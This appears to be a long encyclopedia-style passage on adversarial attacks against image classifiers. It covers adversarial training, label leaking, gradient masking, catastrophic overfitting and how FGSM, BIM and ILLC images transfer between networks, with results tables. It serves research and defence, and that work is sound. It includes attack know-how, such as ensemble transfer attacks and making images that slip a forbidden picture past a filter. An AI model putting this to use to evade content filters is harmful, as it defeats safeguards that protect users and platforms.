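The table gives the trained network's top-1 accuracy in per cent, with the difference from an ordinary Inception v3 in brackets:

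| Test images | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | 77.6 (−0.8) | 73.5 (+42.7) | 74.0 (+46.8) | 74.5 (+47.3) | 73.9 (+44.4) |
| ILLC | 77.4 (−0.9) | 29.1 (+5.8) | 7.5 (+2.0) | 3.0 (+1.2) | 1.5 (+0.8) |
| BIM | 77.4 (−0.9) | 30.0 (−1.4) | 25.2 (−2.9) | 23.5 (−2.9) | 23.2 (−2.7) |

Adversarial training almost closed the accuracy gap between clean and Step-LL images, but it hardly helped against ILLC and made the network slightly worse against BIM. The BIM figures level off at about a quarter, as they did for the ordinary network, so they probably understate the damage.

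Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative images, but this took a lot of computation, gave no robustness and reduced accuracy on clean photographs. They suggested that a network might need to be much larger to resist so many kinds of change. Larger networks did gain more from one-step training. One with twice the usual number of filters was nearly as accurate on one-step images as on clean ones, but no network came close to that accuracy on iterative images.

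### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained on Step-LL instead of the better-known FGSM because a network they trained on FGSM images classified FGSM images more accurately than clean photographs. It classified 76.6 per cent of clean photographs correctly, but 86.2, 87.6, 88.7 and 87.0 per cent of FGSM images at ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16. A network trained and tested on Step-LL images under the same conditions scored 77.3 per cent on clean photographs and between 72.0 and 73.4 per cent on adversarial ones.

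They called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true class to compute the pattern it adds to a photograph. Because this transformation is simple and predictable, a network trained on many such images can learn to recognise the pattern and use it as a clue to the class. At ε = 8, accuracy on the attacked images was 12.1 percentage points higher than on clean photographs, so the attack must have corrected at least 6,000 of the 50,000 validation images.

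Kurakin and colleagues say that an image's label has leaked if the network correctly classifies the adversarial version made with the true label but misclassifies a version made without it. By this definition, labels leaked for 79 of 10,000 digits when the adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014 was attacked at ε = 0.3 of the pixel range. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leak corrected.

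Step-LL avoids the problem because its target class comes from the network's output on the clean photograph. Making the image doesn't require the true label, so the image contains no information about the true class that the photograph lacked. FGSM uses the true label, so it adds such information whenever the network misclassifies the clean photograph. BIM also uses the true label, but the effect disappears there too. Kurakin and colleagues presume that many steps produce results too varied for the network to recognise.

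The effect also appears on CIFAR-10. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019) trained a 56-layer network on equal numbers of clean and FGSM images at a budget of 8. The network correctly classified 87.4 per cent of clean images and 88.5 per cent of FGSM images, but only 0.2 per cent of PGD images.

Kurakin and colleagues advised against evaluating robustness with FGSM or any other one-step method that needs the true label. They recommended one-step methods that don't use the label, such as Step-LL. An evaluator can also replace the true label in FGSM with the class that the network considers most likely, or maximise the cross-entropy between the network's class probabilities for the original image and for the altered one.

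Replacing the label worked poorly as a training method on ImageNet. At ε = 16, a network that Kurakin and colleagues trained this way classified 40.0 per cent of FGSM images correctly, compared with 36.7 per cent for an ordinary network and 72.2 per cent for one trained on Step-LL. The method did better on CIFAR-10, where Davchev and colleagues' network reached 78.6 per cent accuracy under FGSM, but only 13.5 per cent under PGD. Removing the label from the attack stops label leaking, but a one-step test can still greatly overstate robustness.

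### Gradient masking

Tramèr and colleagues traced the remaining gap to the training objective. Instead of the largest loss within the budget, one-step training minimises the loss that a single step causes:

min_θ E[ J(θ, X_FGSM, y) ]

Training can make this number small in two very different ways. The network may have a low loss everywhere within the budget, in which case it is robust. Or the loss may be high at some points within the budget, but the gradient at the original image leads the one-step attack away from them. Both count as success in training, because the same weights determine how the network classifies an image and how strong an attack the training program can compute. Tramèr and colleagues compare the second outcome to reward hacking, in which a learning system meets its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

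They then compared Kurakin and colleagues' Step-LL-trained network with an ordinary Inception v3, at a budget of about 16:

| Measurement | Ordinary network | Step-LL-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from Step-LL, as a share of the loss from an iterative attack | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step changes | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average size of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |
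| Error rate under white-box Step-LL | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Error rate on Step-LL images from other networks | 35.1–43.8% | 35.2–36.3% |

The first row gives the paper's approximation ratio, averaged over 1,000 images. The paper treats the fall to 7 per cent as a sign that the attack has become weaker, although its description of the attack as getting "within 19%" of the optimum loss would make 7 per cent the better result. The iterative attack may also miss the highest loss, so the true shares could be even lower.

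Cosine similarity is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. After training, the cosine similarity between the single step and the change found by an iterative attack was close to 0. The gradient was larger than before, so the loss had not simply become flat. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around individual photographs and found that it curved sharply near the original image, which hid the direction of the largest increase farther away.

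The error rates are the clearest sign that the white-box attack was weak. The trained network misclassified 22.0 per cent of clean photographs. The white-box attack raised that figure by fewer than 5 points, while images made with other networks raised it by 13 or 14. An attacker who has the weights can also use images from other networks, so having the weights should never make the best attack weaker. The trained network's images were also less effective against another network. Its Step-LL images produced an error rate of 36.4 per cent on the ordinary Inception v3, compared with 43.8 per cent for those from an ordinary Inception v4.

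These results contradicted Kurakin and colleagues' conclusion that their network should withstand black-box attacks. They had reasoned that it would because it resisted one-step images and iterative images seldom transfer. But they had made the one-step images for that test using the network's own masked gradient.

The protection was also uneven. For each of 500 correctly classified photographs, Tramèr and colleagues searched for up to 100 adversarial changes that were at right angles to one another but still roughly followed the gradient. At budgets of 10 and 16, they found none for about 80 per cent of the photographs and 90 or more for most of the rest. A search that starts from the gradient would wrongly suggest that the photographs in the 80 per cent are safe.

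### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading part of the loss lies close to the photograph, an attacker can move away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues did this in two stages:

X′ = X + α · sign(N(0, I))

X_adv = X′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(X′, y_true))

N(0, I) gives each pixel value an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0. R+FGSM first moves each value up or down by α, with equal probability, according to the sign of its random number. It then takes an FGSM step of size ε − α, so no value changes by more than ε in total. R+Step-LL replaces the FGSM step with a Step-LL step.

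With α set to half of ε, the random move wastes half the budget, yet the attack became much stronger. These are the top-1 error rates at a budget of about 16:

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Step-LL-trained Inception v3 | Step-LL-trained Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | 69.6% | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| R+Step-LL | 80.0% | 64.8% | 37.5% |
| ILLC, two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 41.6% |

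R+Step-LL and two-step ILLC differ only in the first half of the move, which is random in R+Step-LL and follows the gradient in ILLC. Following the gradient works better than a random direction on the ordinary Inception v3 but worse on the adversarially trained one, which is strong evidence of gradient masking. The larger Inception-ResNet v2 does not show this reversal, although R+Step-LL still causes a much higher error rate on it than Step-LL does. The random step also helped on every ordinary network in the comparison, so the loss seems to be less smooth near the original photograph even without adversarial training.

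Tramèr and colleagues trained a network on the new attack, R+FGSM, using MNIST. The network classified more than 90 per cent of R+FGSM digits correctly, but only 18.0 per cent of digits perturbed by 20 steps of PGD.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, was to compute some of the training images on other networks that were already trained and had fixed weights. For each batch, the program picks the source at random from the fixed networks and the one in training. Updates to the network in training can weaken attacks computed on its own gradient, but they don't change the gradients of the fixed networks.

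The table compares top-1 error rates. The last column gives the highest error from any of several attacks that Tramèr and colleagues computed on networks not used in the training.

| Network and training | Clean | White-box Step-LL | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, Step-LL | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
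| Inception-ResNet v2, Step-LL | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training made the networks more robust to transferred images but slightly less accurate on clean ones. It also reduced the masking. For Inception v3 with two fixed networks, the approximation ratio rose from 7 to 13 per cent, and two-step ILLC again beat R+Step-LL. However, white-box ILLC and R+Step-LL caused about as many errors as they had on the Step-LL-trained network, so the benefit is confined to black-box attacks. In the first round of the 2017 NIPS contest, where attackers had no access to the weights, the Inception-ResNet v2 version came first among 70 defences.

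The choice of fixed networks matters. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) trained 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with Kurakin and colleagues' method and attacked them at ε = 16 with BIM images from other networks. Accuracy was 55.8 per cent on images from an ordinary network but only 28.5 per cent on images from a second network trained in the same way. One-step training therefore seems to leave networks with similar weaknesses, which attacks from ordinary networks largely miss. Na and colleagues then added BIM images from an already defended network to the training data and penalised differences between the new network's internal responses to clean and adversarial images. Together, these changes improved resistance to iterative attacks but weakened resistance to one-step attacks.

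### PGD training and the return of one-step training

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues replaced the single-step attack used in training with projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack. PGD's later steps can get past curvature in the loss near the original image, so masking the first gradient no longer lowers the training loss. Training takes more computation, because seven-step PGD needs seven gradients for the attack before the one that updates the weights.

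Their seven-step CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3 per cent of clean images and 45.8 per cent of PGD images correctly at ε = 8. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, estimated that this training would take about 83 hours on their hardware. They showed that a one-step method could reach similar robustness in minutes. Their version starts at a random point within the budget, takes one FGSM step of size α, and clips:

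δ = U(−ε, ε)

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇J(X + δ, y)), −ε, ε )

They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several settings at ε = 8 and tested each with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts. All the networks in the table used the same techniques for speeding up training.

| Training attack | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, α = 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
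| FGSM from a random start, α = 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

Wong and colleagues describe the one-step method as as effective as PGD training. This is true when it is compared with the published PGD figure of 45.8 per cent. When PGD training uses the same faster techniques, the one-step method is almost 5 points behind, but it takes less than a fifth of the time.

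Masking could in principle produce a good PGD score too, so they also used formal verification on small MNIST networks. This method proves whether any adversarial image exists within the budget, without relying on gradients. At ε = 0.1 of the pixel range, it confirmed that 96.8 per cent of digits were safe for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7 per cent for the PGD-trained one. The computation was too large for ε = 0.3 or for colour photographs.

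Wong and colleagues suggest that the training images must cover the whole permitted region, which would explain why a random start succeeds here when training on R+FGSM had failed. With α at half of ε, R+FGSM changes each pixel value by only −ε, 0 or ε, whereas their method also produces changes in between. Suppose ε = 8, α = 10 and the gradient entry is positive. A change that starts between −2 and 8 ends at 8 after clipping, and one that starts between −8 and −2 ends between 2 and 8, so about three-eighths of the changes finish inside the limit. With α = 16, every change with a non-zero gradient entry finishes at the limit, whatever its starting point, and training fails as it does without a random start.

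On ImageNet, their method produced a network with 43.4 per cent accuracy under PGD at ε = 2 and another with 30.2 per cent at ε = 4. Kurakin and colleagues' network had scored 29.1 and 7.5 per cent under an ILLC attack with only a few steps and no restarts. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ. The newer networks' robustness also came with a much larger loss of accuracy on clean images, where they scored 60.9 and 55.5 per cent, compared with 77.4 per cent for the older network. Both values of ε are far below the 16 used in the original tests.

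### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues found that the networks that scored 0.00 per cent had at first gained accuracy under PGD during training, then suddenly dropped to zero, even on the training images. They named this catastrophic overfitting. When training stopped before the collapse, the network trained from the clean image kept 38.9 per cent accuracy under PGD, though its clean accuracy was only 71.1 per cent.

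Earlier attempts at one-step training may have failed this way. Kurakin and colleagues reported ILLC results only after 140,000 training steps, so we can't tell from their figures whether the Inception v3 was more robust earlier in training.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse by training a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM at ε = 8 and saving its weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44 to 11 per cent, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73 to 80 per cent. The cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Tramèr and colleagues had used a similar measure to compare two finished networks, whereas Pan tracked the masking as it developed. Measurements every 50 batches showed the similarity declining over 200 to 300 batches before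 robustness collapsed, which is too little warning for anyone who checks only once per pass through the training data.

The collapse hardly affected the training loss. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The loss changed by no more than 7.5 per cent, while accuracy under PGD fell by about 70 per cent or more. The training objective would therefore not push the weights back. This agrees with Tramèr and colleagues' argument that one-step training can reach a low loss with either a robust network or a masked gradient.

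Iterative attacks can also overstate a network's robustness if they take too few steps. During Pan's collapse, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86 per cent, while a ten-step attack defeated the network. An evaluator who used only the three-step attack would have reported an improvement.

### One-step training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about what starts the collapse. *Understanding and improving fast adversarial training* (2020) treats it as a loss of local linearity. The paper adds a penalty called GradAlign, which keeps gradients at nearby points aligned, and reports that this prevents the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) identifies an earlier sign. Shortly before the collapse, the attack produces a few training images that lower the loss instead of raising it, and penalising these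 images can prevent the collapse.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted pattern, or trigger, instead of the image's content. Kurakin and colleagues explain label leaking in a similar way, but catastrophic overfitting is a failure against other attacks and can occur even when accuracy on FGSM images does not exceed clean accuracy. *SORA* (2026) groups the many proposed remedies by strategy, such as adding more random noise or adapting the step size during training.

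Pan compared a new method with 19 existing fast methods and two versions of PGD training, using results from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026). The table gives the percentage accuracy of some of these methods under AutoAttack at ε = 8. Tiny-ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and fewer classes.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 |
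| FGSM from a random start | 43.09 | 21.42 | 16.33 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 | 25.37 | 17.87 |
| NuAT | 50.10 | 14.41 | 10.20 |
| LIET | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 |
| Pan's method | 50.45 | 27.15 | 20.47 |
| PGD | 44.33 | 21.44 | 17.04 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 |

Plain FGSM does not score zero here because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best on a validation set, which usually comes from before the collapse. NuAT and LIET are later fast methods. NuAT penalises differences between the network's scores for clean and adversarial images, and does well on CIFAR-10 but badly on the other two collections. Weight averaging smooths the weights over the course of training and adds several points to PGD's results, so the last row is the harder standard. The best fast methods now match it or come close on small images. Pan's method took 1.05 hours per run,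 and PGD took about 2.

Pan's method adds a safeguard to one-step training. After each pass through the data, the program checks accuracy under ten-step PGD and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the safeguard and none of four did with it, but four runs are too few to rule out a collapse rate as high as 53 per cent. The safeguard also cannot restore robustness in plain FGSM training, because the running average loses its robustness too.

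Pan is also a co-author of the benchmark and of LIET, so the ranking still needs independent confirmation. The safeguard also works only if an iterative attack detects the problem. In one failed run of the underlying method, accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the validation images while robustness on the test images disappeared.

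## Which images fool other networks most often?

FGSM images usually fool other networks most often, followed by BIM and then ILLC images, the reverse of their order on the source network. This ranking holds best when the attacker uses a single source network and a budget of about 16. FGSM's lead over BIM depends on how the experimenter counts successes, and BIM usually does better than FGSM when the attacker computes the images on several networks at once.

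### Transfer between four Inception networks

For their November 2016 transfer study, Kurakin and colleagues trained four Inception networks from scratch. Two were ordinary copies of Inception v3 that started from different random weights and saw the training images in different orders. The third was an Inception v3 with exponential linear units (ELUs), which output small negative values where a ReLU outputs zero. The fourth was Inception v4, a later design from the same family.

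For each pair of networks, they took 1,000 random photographs, computed adversarial versions on the source network at ε = 16, and ran both networks on the results. They then kept only the images that had fooled the source, meaning that it classified the clean photograph correctly and the adversarial version incorrectly. The transfer rate is the share of these images that the receiving network also misclassified. Each cell gives the top-1 transfer rate in per cent for FGSM, BIM and ILLC, in that order:

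| Source network | To first v3 | To second v3 | To v3 with ELU | To v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First v3 | – | 56 / 46 / 13 | 58 / 45 / 13 | 47 / 33 / 9 |
| Second v3 | 58 / 41 / 15 | – | 59 / 40 / 13 | 51 / 30 / 10 |
| v3 with ELU | 56 / 44 / 12 | 58 / 44 / 11 | – | 52 / 32 / 9 |
| v4 | 50 / 35 / 12 | 54 / 39 / 13 | 52 / 37 / 13 | – |

FGSM images fooled the other network more often than BIM images in all twelve pairs, by 10 to 21 percentage points, and ILLC images never did so more than 15 per cent of the time. The average rates were 54 per cent for FGSM, 39 per cent for BIM and 12 per cent for ILLC. Each rate comes from several hundred images, so the standard errors are at most about 2.5 points, and chance cannot explain gaps of this size. Changing the activation function made little difference, since images from the first Inception v3 fooled the ELU version about as often as they fooled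 the second copy. Inception v4 was harder to fool.

Kurakin and colleagues concluded from these results that one-step methods are the best choice for black-box attacks. They also suggested that the poor transfer of iterative images gives networks some indirect protection against attackers who don't have the weights.

The filter applies only to the source network, so an image counts as transferred even if the receiving network misclassifies the clean photograph too. Two networks with an accuracy of about 78 per cent don't make exactly the same mistakes, so some of ILLC's 13 per cent may be photographs that the receiving network gets wrong without any attack.

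### Transfer rises with the budget

Kurakin and colleagues also varied ε for one pair of networks, the two ordinary copies of Inception v3, and found that the transfer rate rose with ε for every method. This rate is the number of images that fool both networks divided by the number that fool the source. A larger ε increases both numbers, so the rate did not have to rise. Between ε = 8 and ε = 16, the number that fooled the source grew by less than 1 per cent, while the number that fooled both grew by more than 20 per cent.

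The transfer rate must therefore have grown by a factor of at least 1.20/1.01, or about 1.19. Dividing the rates at ε = 16 between the first and second copies by this factor would put the rates at ε = 8 at most at about 47 per cent for FGSM, 39 per cent for BIM and 11 per cent for ILLC.

Dong and colleagues found a similar trend over a wider range. They computed images on Inception v3 with budgets from 1 to 40 and tested them on ResNet-152, which has a different design. Success on ResNet-152 rose roughly linearly with the budget for both FGSM and BIM. For FGSM, it kept rising even at large budgets, where the attack was becoming less effective on Inception v3. A black-box attacker therefore has good reason to use as large a budget as possible, and the main drawback is that people notice larger changes more easily.

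### Counting every image

Kurakin and colleagues repeated the transfer test without the filter. They computed 1,000 adversarial images on each source network and counted all those that the receiving network misclassified, whether or not they had fooled the source. These are the top-1 error rates in per cent, again for FGSM, BIM and ILLC. Where the source and receiving networks are the same, the attack is white-box.

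| Source network | On first v3 | On second v3 | On v3 with ELU | On v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First v3 | 65 / 78 / 100 | 52 / 51 / 32 | 53 / 50 / 31 | 45 / 42 / 27 |
| Second v3 | 52 / 50 / 35 | 66 / 79 / 99 | 54 / 51 / 34 | 48 / 43 / 29 |
| v3 with ELU | 53 / 47 / 31 | 55 / 46 / 30 | 70 / 74 / 100 | 50 / 40 / 28 |
| v4 | 47 / 43 / 30 | 51 / 46 / 31 | 49 / 45 / 31 | 62 / 73 / 99 |

When images are transferred from the first Inception v3 to the second, FGSM's lead over BIM shrinks from 10 points to 1. The second copy misclassifies about 22 per cent of clean photographs. FGSM raises that error rate by about 30 points, BIM by about 29 and ILLC by about 10. With 1,000 images, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so FGSM and BIM are effectively tied for this pair.

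FGSM images cause a higher error rate than BIM images in all twelve network pairs, averaging 51 per cent against 46. The gap is largest, at 10 points, for images transferred from the ELU network to Inception v4. The three methods rank in the same order by either measure, but BIM is much closer to FGSM on the measure that counts every image.

The reason is that BIM fools the source more often. Suppose that the roughly 220 photographs that the first Inception v3 misclassifies without an attack stay misclassified. The transfer rates then correspond to roughly these numbers of images:

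| Method | Newly fool the first v3, out of 1,000 | Transfer rate to the second v3 | Fool both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 430 | 56% | 240 |
| BIM | 560 | 46% | 260 |
| ILLC | 780 | 13% | 100 |

BIM produces about as many images that fool both networks as FGSM does, but its transfer rate is lower because it also produces many that fool only the source. The filter also leaves a different set of photographs for each method. FGSM's set contains only photographs that the source misclassifies after a single step, and these may be easier to attack on any network. ILLC's set contains nearly every photograph that the source originally classified correctly.

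BIM's numbers could also be too low because of its unexplained plateau on the source networks in this study.

### Which count suits which attacker?

The transfer rate is the relevant measure for an attacker who can choose among many pictures. For instance, someone who wants to get any one forbidden picture past a filter can make hundreds of adversarial images, test them on their own network and submit only those that fool it. The transfer rate is then the chance that a submitted image also fools the filter. This attacker should prefer FGSM, because its lower success rate on their own network only means discarding more images.

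The error rate on all images is the relevant measure for an attacker who alters every available picture to cause as many mistakes as possible. It is also the relevant measure for one who has to disguise a particular photograph and can't swap it for an easier one. For both attackers, an image that fails to fool the source network is useful only if it fools the receiving network anyway. The damage done by the attack is how far this error rate rises above the rate on clean images.

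Later papers disagree about which count is standard. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, describe the filtered version as the most popular measure and call it the fooling rate:

FR = Q / P

P is the number of images that fool the source network, and Q is the number of those that also fool the receiving network. But many benchmarks, including those of Dong and colleagues, report success rates without discarding the images that fail to fool the source. Readers therefore can't tell from the names "transfer rate", "fooling rate" and "success rate" whether an experimenter has discarded those images.

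Gu and colleagues also describe a measure from 2021 that compares the transferred attack with a direct one:

α₁ = ℓ(f_t(X), f_t(X + δ_s)) / ℓ(f_t(X), f_t(X + δ_t))

Here f_t is the receiving network, δ_s is the change computed on the source, δ_t is the change computed on the receiving network, and ℓ measures how far the output moves. A value near 1 means the attacker loses little by not having the receiving network's weights. This distinguishes an image that transfers poorly from a receiving network that is hard to fool by any method.

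### Near misses and gross errors

The near-tie between FGSM and BIM also depends on counting top-1 errors. Top-5 errors show a much larger difference. The table compares the second Inception v3's errors, in per cent, on clean photographs and on images from the first copy:

| | Clean | FGSM | BIM | ILLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 error | about 22 | 52 | 51 | 32 |
| Top-5 error | about 6 | 28 | 17 | 12 |
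| True class ranked second to fifth | about 16 | 24 | 34 | 20 |

More than half of the mistakes that FGSM causes on the second network are gross errors by this standard, compared with a third of those that BIM causes. On the source network, BIM has the larger share of gross errors because it pushes the true class far down the ranking. On another network, the true class of the same image often ranks just below first place.

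For the same pair of networks, the filtered top-5 rates differ even more, at 50 per cent for FGSM, 15 per cent for BIM and 8 per cent for ILLC. An attacker who only needs the network to confuse similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, could therefore use either FGSM or BIM, but one who needs a serious mistake would do better with FGSM.

Gu and colleagues list a finer version of this test, the interest class rank. For an untargeted attack, this is where the receiving network ranks the true class after the attack, so it distinguishes a drop to second place from a drop to five-hundredth. Such measures are still uncommon. According to *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical-imaging networks, the plain success rate remains a primary measure of how well an attack works.

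### A broader test in 2017

Dong and colleagues compared FGSM and BIM on networks that differed more in design. Clean errors don't affect their results, because they used only photographs that every network classified correctly, but images that failed on the source still count. The table gives these success rates in per cent at ε = 16, for FGSM and then BIM:

| Source network | On Inception v3 | On Inception v4 | On Inception-ResNet v2 | On ResNet-152 |
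|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | – | 28.2 / 22.8 | 26.2 / 19.9 | 25.3 / 16.2 |
| Inception v4 | 32.7 / 35.8 | – | 26.6 / 24.7 | 27.2 / 19.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 32.6 / 37.8 | 28.1 / 20.8 | – | 25.8 / 22.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 35.0 / 26.7 | 28.2 / 22.7 | 27.5 / 21.2 | – |

FGSM images fool the other network more often than BIM images in ten of the twelve comparisons, with an average of 28.6 per cent against 24.2. BIM does better only when the images are tested on Inception v3 and made on one of its two relatives, Inception v4 or Inception-ResNet v2. Its lead of 3.1 points with Inception v4 could be chance, but the 5.2 points with Inception-ResNet v2 are harder to explain that way.

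Counting only the images that fooled the source network, Inception-ResNet v2, might reverse even that result. FGSM fooled that network on only 55.3 per cent of the photographs. If these included all the images that fooled Inception v3, FGSM's transfer rate would be 32.6/55.3, or 59 per cent, and BIM's would be about 38 per cent. FGSM's true rate is probably lower, because an image can fool Inception v3 without fooling Inception-ResNet v2, but it would have to be more than a third lower for BIM's rate to remain higher.

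The test also included three networks defended by ensemble adversarial training. This training uses one-step images, and it had made the networks hard to fool with either method. FGSM fooled them on 4.8 to 14.6 per cent of the photographs and BIM on 4.1 to 9.3 per cent, and FGSM still did better for every combination of source and receiving network.

### Several source networks at once

The ranking changes when the attacker has more than one source network. Dong and colleagues combined the class scores of several networks into a weighted average:

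l(X) = Σ_k w_k · l_k(X)

Here l_k(X) is the list of scores from network k, and the weights w_k add up to one. The attacker computes the loss from the averaged scores and then runs FGSM or BIM as if there were only one network. In each test, Dong and colleagues attacked three of the four ordinary networks together, with equal weights, and showed the images to the fourth:

| Receiving network | FGSM | BIM |
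|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% |

BIM now fools the target network more often than FGSM in all four comparisons, by 8 to 26 percentage points. Using several networks instead of the best single source raises BIM's success rate on Inception v3 from 37.8 to 72.1 per cent, but FGSM's only from 35.0 to 45.7. BIM also does better in every comparison when the attacker averages the networks' probabilities or losses instead of their scores, although both methods then succeed somewhat less often.

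BIM also fooled the defended networks more often than FGSM did. With six source networks, BIM run for 20 steps fooled the three held-out defended networks on 18.6, 18.7 and 9.9 per cent of the photographs, and FGSM fooled them on 15.4, 15.0 and 6.4 per cent.

The iterative method's advantage with several source networks is less consistent under an L2 budget, which limits the Euclidean length of the change. When Dong and colleagues tested such a budget, again with six source networks, the iterative method fooled three of the four ordinary networks more often than the one-step method did. The one-step method did better on all three defended networks and narrowly better on ResNet-152, the fourth ordinary network, by 46.6 to 44.7 per cent. Kurakin and colleagues' advice to use one-step methods for black-box attacks is therefore safest for an attacker with a single source network.

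### Clipping after the attack

Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, questioned the usual practice of comparing attacks at a few chosen settings. An attack may transfer better simply because it changes the image more, and settings that suit one attack may be too weak for another. They therefore ran each attack with a very large change, then clipped the result to a range of smaller limits.

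Petrov and Hospedales used five networks: VGG16 and VGG19 (closely related designs from 2014), Inception v3, Xception and Inception-ResNet v2. They also attacked the two VGG networks as one combined classifier and the three Inception-type networks as another. Their test set contained just under 500 photographs from five classes, all of which every network classified correctly with at least 98 per cent confidence. FGSM took one step of 100, and BIM took 100 steps of 1 without clipping. After clipping the images, they rounded the pixel values to whole numbers.

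For each method, the table gives the average success rate across the classifiers when the images came from the source that worked best:

| Limit on the change | FGSM, from the combined VGG networks | BIM, from VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 48% |
| 20 | 63% | 70% |
| 30 | 71% | 81% |
| 40 | 77% | 86% |
| 50 | 83% | 88% |
| 60 | 87% | 89% |
| 70 | 90% | 89% |

FGSM and BIM images fool other networks equally often at a limit of 10, and BIM images do so more often at limits from 20 to 60. The attack differs slightly from the one in the earlier experiments, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Clipping an FGSM change of 100 to a limit of 20 gives the ordinary FGSM image for ε = 20, because FGSM moves each pixel value in only one direction. Clipping a long BIM run to 20 gives a different image from ordinary BIM, because BIM has computed most of its gradients well outside the limit and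 any pixel value that has drifted by more than 20 ends up at the limit. The clipped image can therefore contain a larger overall change than BIM would normally make within the same limit.

The averages also include the source network, where iterative attacks have their greatest advantage, so we can't tell from them how much of BIM's lead comes from other networks. With all the attacks in the study, images from the VGG networks generally fooled other networks more often than images from the Inception family.

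### Transformers and vision-language models

Benchmarks from 2026 still include the old methods as baselines. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. They computed most of their images on ResNet-50, with ε = 16 and ten steps of 1.6 for the untargeted iterative attacks. The receiving networks included four vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate, whereas convolutional networks slide small filters across the picture.

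| Network | Type | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (source) | Convolutional | 49.2% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | Convolutional | 48.2% | 33.6% |
| Inception v3 | Convolutional | 32.8% | 17.7% |
| ViT | Transformer | 11.9% | 7.5% |
| PiT | Transformer | 14.1% | 11.7% |
| Visformer | Transformer | 18.7% | 14.4% |
| Swin | Transformer | 19.4% | 15.7% |

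FGSM images fool all seven receiving networks in the table more often than BIM images do. The difference is 15 to 18 percentage points on the convolutional networks but only about 2 to 4 on the transformers, which neither method fools often. FGSM also does better against all five defences in the benchmark, but the rates on an adversarially trained network are almost equal, at 40.0 per cent for FGSM and 39.7 for BIM. Wang and colleagues count all misclassified images, so most of that network's errors may have nothing to do with the attack.

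The benchmark's average fooling rates are 30.3 per cent for FGSM and 27.7 per cent for BIM, but these include ResNet-50, the network used to make the images. Without it, the averages are 28.7 and 21.7 per cent, so FGSM's lead grows from 2.6 to 7.0 points. Newer methods have much higher averages. MEF, the best gradient-based attack in the benchmark, fools Inception v3 on 91.4 per cent of the images and ViT on 68.4 per cent.

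These results support the 2016 ranking of FGSM above BIM, but they come from only one source network. They don't test ILLC's last place, because this comparison omits ILLC, as do those of Dong and colleagues and Petrov and Hospedales. Outside image classification, *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) reports a similar advantage for FGSM over PGD when malware altered to fool a neural network is tested on a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees.

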